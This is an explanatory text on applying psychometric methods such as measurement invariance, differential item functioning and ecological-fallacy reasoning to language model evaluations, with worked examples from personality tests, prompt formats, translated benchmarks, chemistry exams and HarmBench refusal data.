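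One common measure is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming the items are unrelated. Another is the RMSEA, which measures misfit and should be low. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts a restriction if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015, but notes that researchers have not agreed on the best cut-offs.

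A test that fails on a few items may still be usable. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the parameters of those items differ between groups and uses the remaining items to link the scales. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* gives an example in which the groups are the same people at different times. On a scale of negative feelings, the intercept for "scared" fell from 2.51 to 2.14 and for "distressed" from 2.60 to 2.28, so someone whose negative feelings had not changed would have scored about 0.7 points lower in total. Once the researchers let these two intercepts vary, the rest of the scale passed. This approach depends on the other items being invariant, and psychometricians have separate methods for checking items one at a time.

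Some researchers consider these requirements too strict. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examined social and political trust in European Social Survey data from 39 countries and 546,954 respondents. Country averages of simple composite scores were practically indistinguishable from scores based on a model that allows approximate invariance. This is a good reason not to discard a ranking of countries because it fails one of the requirements. But errors can cancel when thousands of people's answers are averaged, as they did in the example with unequal loadings, so agreement between country averages does not show that two people with the same score have the same level of trust.

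### Personality tests on people and models

Researchers have often given language models personality questionnaires written for people, usually ones that measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Calling a model "agreeable" based on its answers assumes the questionnaire works the same way for models as for people.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first gave the models a 50-item questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had answered online. Such questionnaires contain forward items ("I am extraverted") and reverse items ("I am introverted"). Testers flip the scores on the reverse items, so a consistent respondent should score about the same on both kinds. The researchers subtracted one average from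 the other to measure each respondent's tendency to agree with everything. On a five-point scale, the difference was close to 0 for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a larger difference than almost everyone in the human sample, but GPT-4's was larger than only 89% of people's.

The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Each model filled it in 100 times, playing a different persona each time. Human answers fall into five clear clusters of items, one per trait, but none of the models' answers did. The researchers then fitted factor models, treating a CFI of 0.95 as acceptable. With a single factor for each trait, the fit was poor for both GPT-4 (0.78) and people (0.79). Adding the three narrower facets that the BFI-2's designers had built into each trait raised the human CFI to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's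 to 0.55. Because no model reached an acceptable fit even on its own, the researchers could not compare loadings, intercepts or residual variances between people and models.

A later position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), shows the mismatch for a single item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure openness. The item's loading on openness was 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4 without personas, and GPT-4's loadings on the other four traits were no higher. When scores are standardised, the square of the loading is the share of variance that the trait explains, so openness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

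The position paper also explains why a "human-like" average is weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality. In one reference sample, people's average trait scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale. If half of the items are reverse-scored, a model that gives the same answer to every item averages exactly 3, which is within that range even though its answers didn't depend on the items' content.

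These experiments covered only a few models, all from 2023, but larger studies have since reached similar conclusions. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. It first found that the original items of five Big Five inventories did not suit language models, though items adapted for models could. It then gave the best inventory to every model. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so highly correlated (at least 0.92) that they were practically one trait. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training pushes scores towards socially desirable traits.

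Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer an explanation for the differences that do appear. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had also answered. Their analysis gives each respondent a trait level θ and a response bias b, which is a tendency to choose the high or low end of the scale whatever the item is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected averages are

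forward items: θ + b

reverse items, before flipping: 6 − θ + b

A model with a neuroticism of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both forward and reverse items. It would score 4, fairly neurotic, on a questionnaire with only forward items, and 6 − 4 = 2, fairly calm, on one with only reverse items.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the forward items will score low on the reverse items, so the correlation between the two averages will be negative, whereas it will be positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which for neuroticism gives 9% for people (a correlation of −0.82) and 84% for models (+0.68). Across all five traits, the share was 9–16%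 for people and 81–90% for models.

In terms of the ladder, bias acts like an intercept that varies by respondent, and it varies far more among models than among people. A balanced questionnaire cancels this bias in the total score. The remainder is small, since the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint. This agrees with the small differences that Zierahn and colleagues found.

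An unbalanced questionnaire can make the bias look like a reliable personality. Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, including measures of risk-taking. The fewer reverse items an instrument had, the more consistent the models' answers looked (correlation −0.95). More capable models were less biased. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had on average about half the bias of the open-weight models, but still about two and a half times that of the average human profile. A safety team that measured a model's risk-taking with forward items alone could therefore be measuring its tendency to choose one end of the scale.

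### Prompt formats as groups

The same reasoning applies when one model answers the same questions in different formats. The score often changes when an evaluator switches between numbered and lettered answer options, reorders them, or rewords the instruction. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, treats each prompt format as a group and examines whether the test is invariant across formats.

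The usual sequence of invariance tests is poorly suited to comparing many prompt formats. The OECD's *Invariance analyses in large scale studies* notes that, in surveys spanning many countries, the usual fit criteria can perform poorly, although they work well for a few groups. Prompt formats quickly outnumber countries, because every choice of wording combines with every choice of order and layout. The dissertation uses DOVE, a collection of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs introduced in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Predictions Dataset* (2025). It analyses the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations.

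Its method, PrismEval, splits the variation in performance into two parts. The first is the main effect of each prompt variable, such as the order of the options. The second is a residual effect on each item, from particular combinations of prompt choices, beyond the main effects. For a simplified example using the Rasch formula, suppose that a model with an ability of 1 faces two items of difficulty 0, so that it passes each 73% of the time. A new layout raises the difficulty of every item by 0.5, which lowers the pass probability to 62%. The layout also makes the second item ambiguous, which raises that item's difficulty by another 1.5 and lowers its pass probability to 27%.

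A user who knows how much a layout generally lowers scores can correct for it on any ordinary item. But that correction would predict 62% for the ambiguous item, and the user would discover the actual figure of 27% only by testing that item in that layout.

PrismEval found that scores depended strongly on the prompt and that some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had their own shifts in difficulty beyond these general effects, and the dissertation attributes those shifts to ambiguity in the tasks. In simulations, the method recovered the true values accurately when it had enough prompt configurations. So for most of the tasks studied, corrections shared across tasks but specific to each model may remove much of the prompt's effect.

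Some of this apparent sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared seven models under 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, scoring the answers with both fixed rules and an AI judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the fixed rules, but varied by only 17 points under the AI judge. A fixed rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it appears in an unexpected form, which makes the template look harder than it is. In that case, the scorer is the reason the test isn't invariant, and either a better scorer or better prompts could fix the problem.

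### What counts as a population of test-takers

The main difficulty in applying these ideas to AI is deciding what counts as an individual. Meredith's definition selects groups from a parent population of individuals for whom the test is appropriate. Individuals are usually easy to identify when the population is people, but for language models, researchers disagree about whether an individual is a model, a single run or a persona. Sühr and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems.

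In the position paper's GPT-4 example, the human loading of 0.60 reflects differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's loading of 0.25 reflects differences between 100 runs of one model, which come from random sampling of its answers. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, their answers would vary with mood and attention, and we would have little reason to expect that variation to produce the same 0.60 loading. GPT-4's answers also varied little, with 18 of the 60 items getting the same answer in every run. The paper accepts that treating a model as a population is disputable, and its conclusion applies only if a model is treated that way.

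Personas create more variation, but that variation comes from the experimenter. One persona in the 2023 study is a vegan who practises yoga daily, works in marketing and meditates a lot. A hundred such personas might not differ along five personality traits the way a hundred people do. Sühr and colleagues point out that it is unclear how playing a persona would affect the validity of a personality test even for human respondents.

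A fairer version of the method bases the personas on real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires using the profiles of actual Lithuanian employees, then compared the models' answers with the employees' own. On a work engagement scale, 10 of the models produced loadings that resembled the human ones no more closely than expected by chance. The other 27 did better than chance, but that is far from showing that their loadings were equal to the human ones. Regressions trained on the models' answers predicted new employees' scores less accurately than guessing the average would (a mean R² of −0.14), whereas regressions trained on human data had a mean R² of 0.28. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to test invariance before they substitute simulated scores for human ones.

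A third option is to treat each model as one individual, as Zierahn's and Meyer's teams did. This fits how people use the results, because a buyer or regulator usually wants to know about a particular model. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, comparing models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour on real tasks. But nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. Many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few pretrained ones, so 244 models from 49 families provide less independent evidence than 244 unrelated people would.

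Writing a questionnaire specifically for models does not solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) pools repeated runs from all 25 models to look for a factor structure, then checks that structure with each model as one unit. It finds five factors, but the models' self-descriptions do not predict their behavior.

With prompt formats, differences in population seem less of a problem, because the same five models appear in every group. Invariance still requires comparing test-takers at the same level of the construct, and the dissertation on PrismEval acknowledges that a prompt can change a model's capability as well as a task's difficulty. The pass probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so if a layout lowers every score by the same amount, the data cannot show whether the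 tasks became harder or the model became less able. This uniform drop is a failure of invariance if ability is regarded as a fixed property of the model, but if ability is ascribed to the model and prompt together, only shifts on particular tasks count.

An evaluator can detect some failures without answering these questions. Whatever a model's level of neuroticism, its averages on forward and reverse items should add up to about 6 on a five-point scale if it is responding to their content. The model with a bias of 1 averages 4 on each, for a total of 8, which an evaluator can see from its answers alone. Comparing a model's tendency to agree with that of a million people requires data from those people but not from other models. To test the effect of a prompt's format, an evaluator can reorder the answer options, ask the model again and see whether its choice changes.

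The human structure did not appear whether researchers defined the test-taker as a run of GPT-4, a persona, or one of 244 separate models. This supports the finding somewhat, because a critic who rejects one of these samples still has to explain the results from the others.

A model that answers opposite items with perfect consistency might still have different loadings from people, so checking for consistency can expose a failure of invariance but cannot establish invariance. Estimating loadings requires variation across some population. Before relying on a questionnaire score for one model, a buyer can run this check and discard the score if the answers conflict. If the answers are consistent, the buyer has ruled out one large source of error but still does not know whether a 4 in agreeableness means the same for this model as for a person.

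## Differential item functioning: finding the items that behave differently

A benchmark can fail an invariance test because of only a few items. Psychometricians look for such items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if it is easier for one group than for another among test-takers of equal ability. A gap in raw pass rates is not enough to establish DIF, since one group may be more able.

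Suppose that 120 of 200 English-trained models pass an item, but only 80 of 200 Chinese-trained models do. Sorting the models by their total scores on the benchmark could reveal either of two patterns:

| | English-trained, low total | Chinese-trained, low total | English-trained, high total | Chinese-trained, high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability gap | 15 of 50 pass (30%) | 45 of 150 pass (30%) | 105 of 150 pass (70%) | 35 of 50 pass (70%) |
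| DIF | 40 of 100 pass (40%) | 20 of 100 pass (20%) | 80 of 100 pass (80%) | 60 of 100 pass (60%) |

In the first row, models with similar totals do equally well on the item. The overall 20-point gap arises because more of the English-trained models have high totals. In the second row, both groups have the same mix of totals, but the Chinese-trained models do 20 points worse on the item at each total.

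Two groups of models can have very different average scores without any detectable DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507. But when the researchers compared closed and open-weight models with similar estimated refusal ability, they found no item on which the two groups reliably differed.

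### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares test-takers who have similar total scores. One group, the reference group, serves as the baseline, and the focal group is the one that the item may disadvantage. The evaluator sorts everyone into strata by total score and counts four things in each stratum: reference passes (A), reference failures (B), focal passes (C) and focal failures (D). With N for the number of test-takers in a stratum, the common odds ratio is

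(sum of A × D / N) / (sum of B × C / N)

With the English-trained models as the reference group, the DIF row gives

low stratum: 40 × 80 / 200 = 16 and 60 × 20 / 200 = 6

high stratum: 80 × 40 / 200 = 16 and 20 × 60 / 200 = 6

common odds ratio: (16 + 16) / (6 + 6) = 2.67

The odds of passing (passes divided by failures) are therefore 2.67 times as high for English-trained models as for Chinese-trained models with similar totals. The same calculation gives exactly 1 for the ability-gap row.

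Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes how Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, grades the size of DIF. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35, so an item with no DIF scores 0 and an item that is harder for the focal group scores below 0. Ignoring the sign, ETS treats values below 1 as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate and above 1.5 as large. The odds ratio of 2.67 here gives −2.35 × ln(2.67) = −2.3, which is large. ETS would drop such an item unless content experts could justify keeping it.

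Briggs recommends flagging an item only if the difference is also statistically significant. In this example, chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in 100,000 tries.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can use the exact score instead of a few strata, and can detect DIF that changes with ability. It models the logarithm of the odds of passing as

log-odds = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × group + β3 × score × group

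where group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The evaluator fits the equation three times, first with the score alone, then with the group term added, and finally with the product term as well. If adding the group term significantly improves the fit, the item shows uniform DIF, meaning that the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every ability level. If adding the product term improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

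For the DIF row, with a score of 0 for the low stratum and 1 for the high stratum, the equation is

log-odds = −0.41 + 1.79 × score − 0.98 × group

Since e^0.98 is 2.67, the group term reproduces the Mantel-Haenszel result. The product term is zero because the odds ratio is 2.67 in both strata.

Suppose the two groups swap results in the high stratum, where 60 English-trained and 80 Chinese-trained models now pass. The item then favours English-trained models among weak models and Chinese-trained models among strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio becomes (16 + 6) / (6 + 16) = 1, the value for a fair item, but the coefficient of the product term in the logistic equation is now 1.96. Briggs found a similar case in a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. The Mantel-Haenszel method detected no DIF on item 26, but a logistic regression that matched students on estimated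 ability found clear non-uniform DIF.

### Item response theory with anchor items

A total score is an imperfect stand-in for ability. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in their review, *Differential Item Functioning*, that total scores contain all the available information about ability only if the Rasch model holds, which assumes that every item is equally discriminating. With item response theory, the evaluator instead estimates ability along with each item's difficulty and discrimination, then compares those item properties between groups.

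An ability scale has no natural zero. Suppose the focal group is 0.5 units more able on average, but an evaluator analyses the groups separately and sets each group's average ability to 0. Every item will then look 0.5 units easier for the focal group, although none has DIF.

Anchor items, which the evaluator assumes behave alike in both groups, prevent this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the reference group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.
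2. Require the anchors to have the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, and use them to estimate the focal group's average and spread.
3. Fit the model twice, once with the studied item's properties equal in both groups and once with them free to differ.
4. Test whether the second model fits significantly better.

If the focal group finds the anchors 0.5 units easier than the reference group does, the model estimates the focal group's ability as 0.5 units higher. An item that is 1.3 units easier for the focal group then has 0.8 units of DIF. DIF is uniform if only the item's difficulty differs between the groups, and non-uniform if its discrimination differs.

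### When biased items cancel out

Items with DIF can leave the total score looking fair. Suppose the benchmark contains a mirror image of the item in the DIF row, on which the Chinese-trained models pass 40% of the time in the low stratum and 80% in the high one, and the English-trained models 20% and 60%. Both groups then expect the same total from the pair:

low stratum: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 passes

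high stratum: 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 passes

An audit of total scores would not reveal this difference, which doesn't matter to anyone who needs only the total. But a company that needs one of these two tasks would misjudge a Chinese-trained model's pass rate by 20 percentage points if it relied on the pass rate of English-trained models with the same total score.

When most of the affected items favour the same group, their effects add up. On Briggs's mathematics test, an analysis that repeatedly re-estimated ability after allowing for DIF flagged five items. Accounting for them reduced the gap between male and female averages from 0.137 to 0.087 standard deviations, or about 37%. Yet no student's estimated ability moved by more than 0.14 units, which is less than the typical measurement error of 0.38. The DIF therefore mattered for comparing the two groups but hardly affected any one student's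 overall result.

### Choosing the anchors

An evaluator needs fair items to find the unfair ones, but usually doesn't know in advance which items are fair. Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five Rasch items. Three behave alike in both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. Suppose the focal group's true average ability is 0 and an evaluator picks the fifth item as the anchor:

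| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage for the focal group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The three fair items now appear biased against the focal group, and the most biased item appears fair. Both rows predict the same answers, so collecting more answers to these items would not reveal the mistake. The data do determine the differences between items. Item 5 favours the focal group by 0.8 units more than item 1 in both rows, but the evaluator cannot tell from that alone which of the two is biased.

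Matching on total scores has the same weakness, because the total serves as the anchor and may include biased items. A common remedy, called purification, is to flag items that show DIF, remove them from the matching score and repeat until the set of flagged items stops changing. However, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result of such stepwise selection can depend on the starting anchors and the exact procedure, and that the final anchors may still include items with DIF.

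Another approach is to choose the scale with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. In the example, the sum is 1.4 for the true row and 2.6 for the mistaken one, so this rule picks correctly. The rule in effect assumes that the median item is fair. If three of the five items were 0.8 units easier for the focal group, it would treat those three as fair and flag the other two. Briggs notes that if every item is biased against a group, no score taken from the test can distinguish that bias from lower ability.

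### One benchmark in many languages

Translated benchmarks are a good place to look for DIF because each item exists in several languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models in 7 languages on 400 items from Global MMLU, a knowledge test. All were open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups being compared are the languages, and each group contains the same models.

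The researchers used the Rasch model to estimate every item's difficulty separately in each language. They then aligned each language's scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. This alignment removes any general drop in performance in a language such as Swahili. Finally, they tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English, with a correction to limit false alarms to about 5% of the flagged items.

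On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items shifted significantly, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. Without Swahili, that average would be about 24%. These percentages exclude the anchors. On MGSM, the researchers tested 187 of the 250 items, so if none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of the whole benchmark did.

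For a model with a 50% chance of passing an item in English, translation changed that chance by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for the flagged items. So even a Swahili-speaking user who knew how much worse a model generally does in Swahili could expect a 50% chance of success on a problem where the true chance was 12% or 88%.

Model rankings held up much better. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items in one language by difficulty alone, then checked whether scores on that half ranked models in the same order as the full benchmark in another language. For models not used in the selection, the median rank correlation was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. When they also used discrimination to select items, the Global MMLU figure fell to 0.777.

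These high correlations come more from averaging than from item response theory, since choosing items by their average pass rate did equally well, at 0.954 and 0.879. With over a hundred items in an MGSM subset, some shifts in difficulty help a model and others hurt it, and a shift that affects all models equally does not change their order. A buyer who wants the best of several small models for Swahili can learn a lot from results in another language, but a user with one problem cannot rely on its difficulty in English.

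The percentages are less certain than the general finding. The researchers chose the anchors from the same data in which they looked for DIF, so an unlucky choice could have moved every estimate. They also tested for DIF only with the Rasch model, which can misclassify an ability gap as DIF. If models are one unit less able in Swahili, an item with a discrimination of 2 loses 2 units of log-odds and one with a discrimination of 0.5 loses half a unit. The Rasch model has no discrimination term, so the first item appears to have become harder and the second easier. This could inflate the figures for the languages in which models do worst.

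The study's difficulty rankings agreed better across languages for science items than for other items, yet STEM had the highest share of items with DIF (45.1%) and the humanities the lowest (23.5%). One possible reason is that STEM items vary more in difficulty, so even a large shift in an item's difficulty may not change its rank much.

### Students and chatbots on the same exams

People and chatbots can also serve as the two groups. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The researchers gave both exams to six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot took each exam 20 times in separate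 sessions, and the researchers treated the 120 runs per exam as artificial students.

In chemistry, the average scores were close, at about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots. But the chatbots did better on 14 items and worse on 8, and some of the differences in each direction were more than 40 percentage points. The gains added up to about 3.5 marks and the losses to 2.4, leaving a difference of about one mark out of 22.

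To test for DIF, Zeinfeld and colleagues matched students and chatbot runs on their scores on all the other items, leaving out students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 items on each test.

The team then ran placebo tests to see how many flags might be false. They replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students and repeated both analyses 50 times for each exam. Since both groups were now students, any flag was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method produced occasional false alarms on many items, at rates of up to 10%. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam but flagged three chemistry items in more than 10% of the runs. Results on those three items barely correlated with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend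 logistic regression, restricted to items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20. This rule removes one of the 10 flagged chemistry items.

Two chemistry experts read the flagged items independently and then agreed on explanations for eight of them:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots avoided a common misconception about dissolving salt |
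| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots kept track of concentrations through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots applied conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots followed the rules for oxidation states |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students understood the conventions of the diagrams |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students understood the conventions of the diagrams |
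| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students coped better with the wording and a long calculation |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students noticed what the wording implied about gas volumes |

These explanations are plausible but untested. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they read it, and they did not look at unflagged items for comparison. They also used multi-step work to explain both the chatbots' success on item 16 and their failure on item 14. A stronger test would have them predict the direction of DIF on new items.

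The placebo tests don't check for error caused by repeated runs of the same chatbot. Students in a random sample are separate people, but the 120 runs came from only six chatbots, so one chatbot's quirk can count 20 times. For the same reason, the 47.9% on item 6 may not be any one chatbot's pass probability. A teacher who wants to know whether a particular chatbot can solve that item needs that chatbot's own results.

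### Few models and overlapping abilities

Most DIF studies of AI have a problem with testing related models. Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and caution that the apparent DIF may be inflated because models from the same developer are related.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark. They split the people and organisations that published the models into two halves and estimated DIF separately in each. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Differences between families are therefore not just noise, though most flagged items did not replicate.

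The choice of matching score can matter more than the number of models. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall HarmBench scores, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 of 398 items. When they matched the models separately on each of HarmBench's three kinds of request (direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text), only one flag remained.

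One explanation is that HarmBench measures more than one ability. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it has memorised the text, while refusing to help with a cyberattack does not. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths, which look like DIF on single items. A statistical model with three abilities predicted unseen results better than one with a single ability, which supports this explanation. But the finer matching could also have hidden real DIF. If a developer's models do unusually badly on many items of one kind, matching on that kind of item treats the weakness as low ability. Stewart and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with their data.

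Briggs calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for bias, because a flagged item may measure a second ability that belongs to the construct. If reading diagrams is part of chemistry, items 6 and 7 are fair, and the chatbots are worse at that part of the subject. A test designer deciding whether to delete an item needs to know whether it is biased or fair. Either way, the total score is misleading for someone forecasting how a chatbot will do on a diagram question.

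Deleting flagged items can also change which model comes out ahead. Zheng and Yang rescored models using only the half of the items with the least DIF. Of all comparisons between models from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% reversed. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% reversed on four of the benchmarks. Random halves with a similar mix of topics and difficulty reversed 11.4% to 25.2% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF half reversed no more pairs than random halves did.

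No family gained consistently from the rescoring, and Zheng and Yang do not regard the low-DIF half as a better test. But given their result, a lead of less than one point is little reason for a buyer to choose one model over another from a different family.

All these comparisons also depend on choosing the right groups. Wallin and Huang give the example of an item that shows little DIF by gender or language background but behaves differently for multilingual girls. An evaluator who has recorded both characteristics can test the combination. If the relevant characteristic wasn't recorded, a mixture model can group test-takers by their answers alone. But it must then estimate the groups and the DIF from the same data, and working out what the members of each group have in common takes further evidence.

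## Why a pattern across many models need not hold inside one

Many findings about groups of models stop applying when an evaluator narrows the group to a single model. For example, models that score well on reasoning benchmarks also tend to score well on knowledge benchmarks. Because that correlation describes how models differ from one another, it doesn't show what would happen inside one model, such as whether extra training in reasoning would also improve its knowledge.

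Psychologists often illustrate the problem with typing. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that, in a study of 168,000 people, the fastest typists made fewer mistakes. This is presumably because they have had more practice. But a typist who tries to go faster than usual will make more mistakes. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, followed an example by the psychologist Ellen Hamaker and simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. Across the typists, speed and errors had a correlation of −0.70 on the first occasion. The correlations within individual typists clustered around +0.3.

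Both results can hold because a survey taken at one moment mixes two sources of covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together:

covariance across people = covariance of their personal averages + average covariance within a person

In Kurz's simulation, the first term is −0.8. Each typist's own variation is only a quarter as large as the differences between typists, so the second term is 0.3 × 0.25² = 0.02. The sum is −0.78. If the second term had the opposite sign, so that typists became more accurate when they sped up, the expected correlation across typists would move only from −0.74 to −0.77. A survey of 50 people could not detect that difference. The ecological fallacy is reading a group-level correlation as a fact about individuals.

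### When the two levels agree

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics, to state when researchers may generalise from a population to an individual. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain its two conditions in *Ergodicity in psychology*. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for every individual.

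Learning breaks the first condition, since a student who is getting better at calculus will probably become less frustrated by it. Hamaker and Schuurman describe schoolchildren who break the second. They all tended to feel more in control after doing well, but some then worked harder and others relaxed. Kurz's typists fail the second condition more mildly, because they all react to speed in the same way and only their averages differ. If their averages were equal, the first term of the equation would be zero and the survey would recover the relation within each typist. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009), argue that psychological processes rarely meet the conditions.

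Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the gap between group and individual results in six datasets with repeated measurements of each participant. Discover's *Psychology, Neuroscience* describes one of them, in which 43 people with depression or anxiety rated their mood four times a day for a month. Group and individual averages agreed to some extent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. But Fisher and colleagues found that the variance around those averages was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The group average was therefore a reasonable first guess about a person, but that guess could be much further off than the spread within the group suggested.

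Some correlations even changed sign between the population and the individual. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* highlights fear and avoidance, which had only positive correlations across people. In one subgroup, the two were uncorrelated within individuals, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

### What a general factor explains

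Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Borsboom and colleagues ask what it would mean for Einstein's intelligence to cause his answers on an IQ test. A cause has to vary along with its effect, but the usual models treat Einstein's intelligence as a constant. They argue that saying Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only restates a comparison between him and less intelligent people.

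They contrast intelligence with height, which has the same effect within one person as between two people. Platform shoes, for example, would let Einstein reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, and finding the same general factor in a thousand more samples of people would not show it. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any cause must act within a subject. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

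AI researchers also find a general factor across models, and one obvious explanation is model size, the number of adjustable parameters in the network. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. Model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Much of the apparent "general ability" may therefore just reflect larger models doing better at nearly everything.

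The thesis proposes a model that includes size as a separate variable and converts the scores to a logistic scale. The dominant factor then splits into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. The thesis attributes this improvement to separating size from capability. However, the logistic scale seems to account for most of it, because a version with that scale but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The new model also predicted scores on unseen subtasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

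Whichever analysis is right, a single model's size is the same for every puzzle it attempts. Size can help explain why the model outperforms a smaller one, but not why it solves one logic puzzle and fails the next.

A composite score also reflects much besides ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. Who contributed the model accounted for about 9%, probably because contributors differ in training data and methods that nobody recorded. The model's architecture accounted for only 4%.

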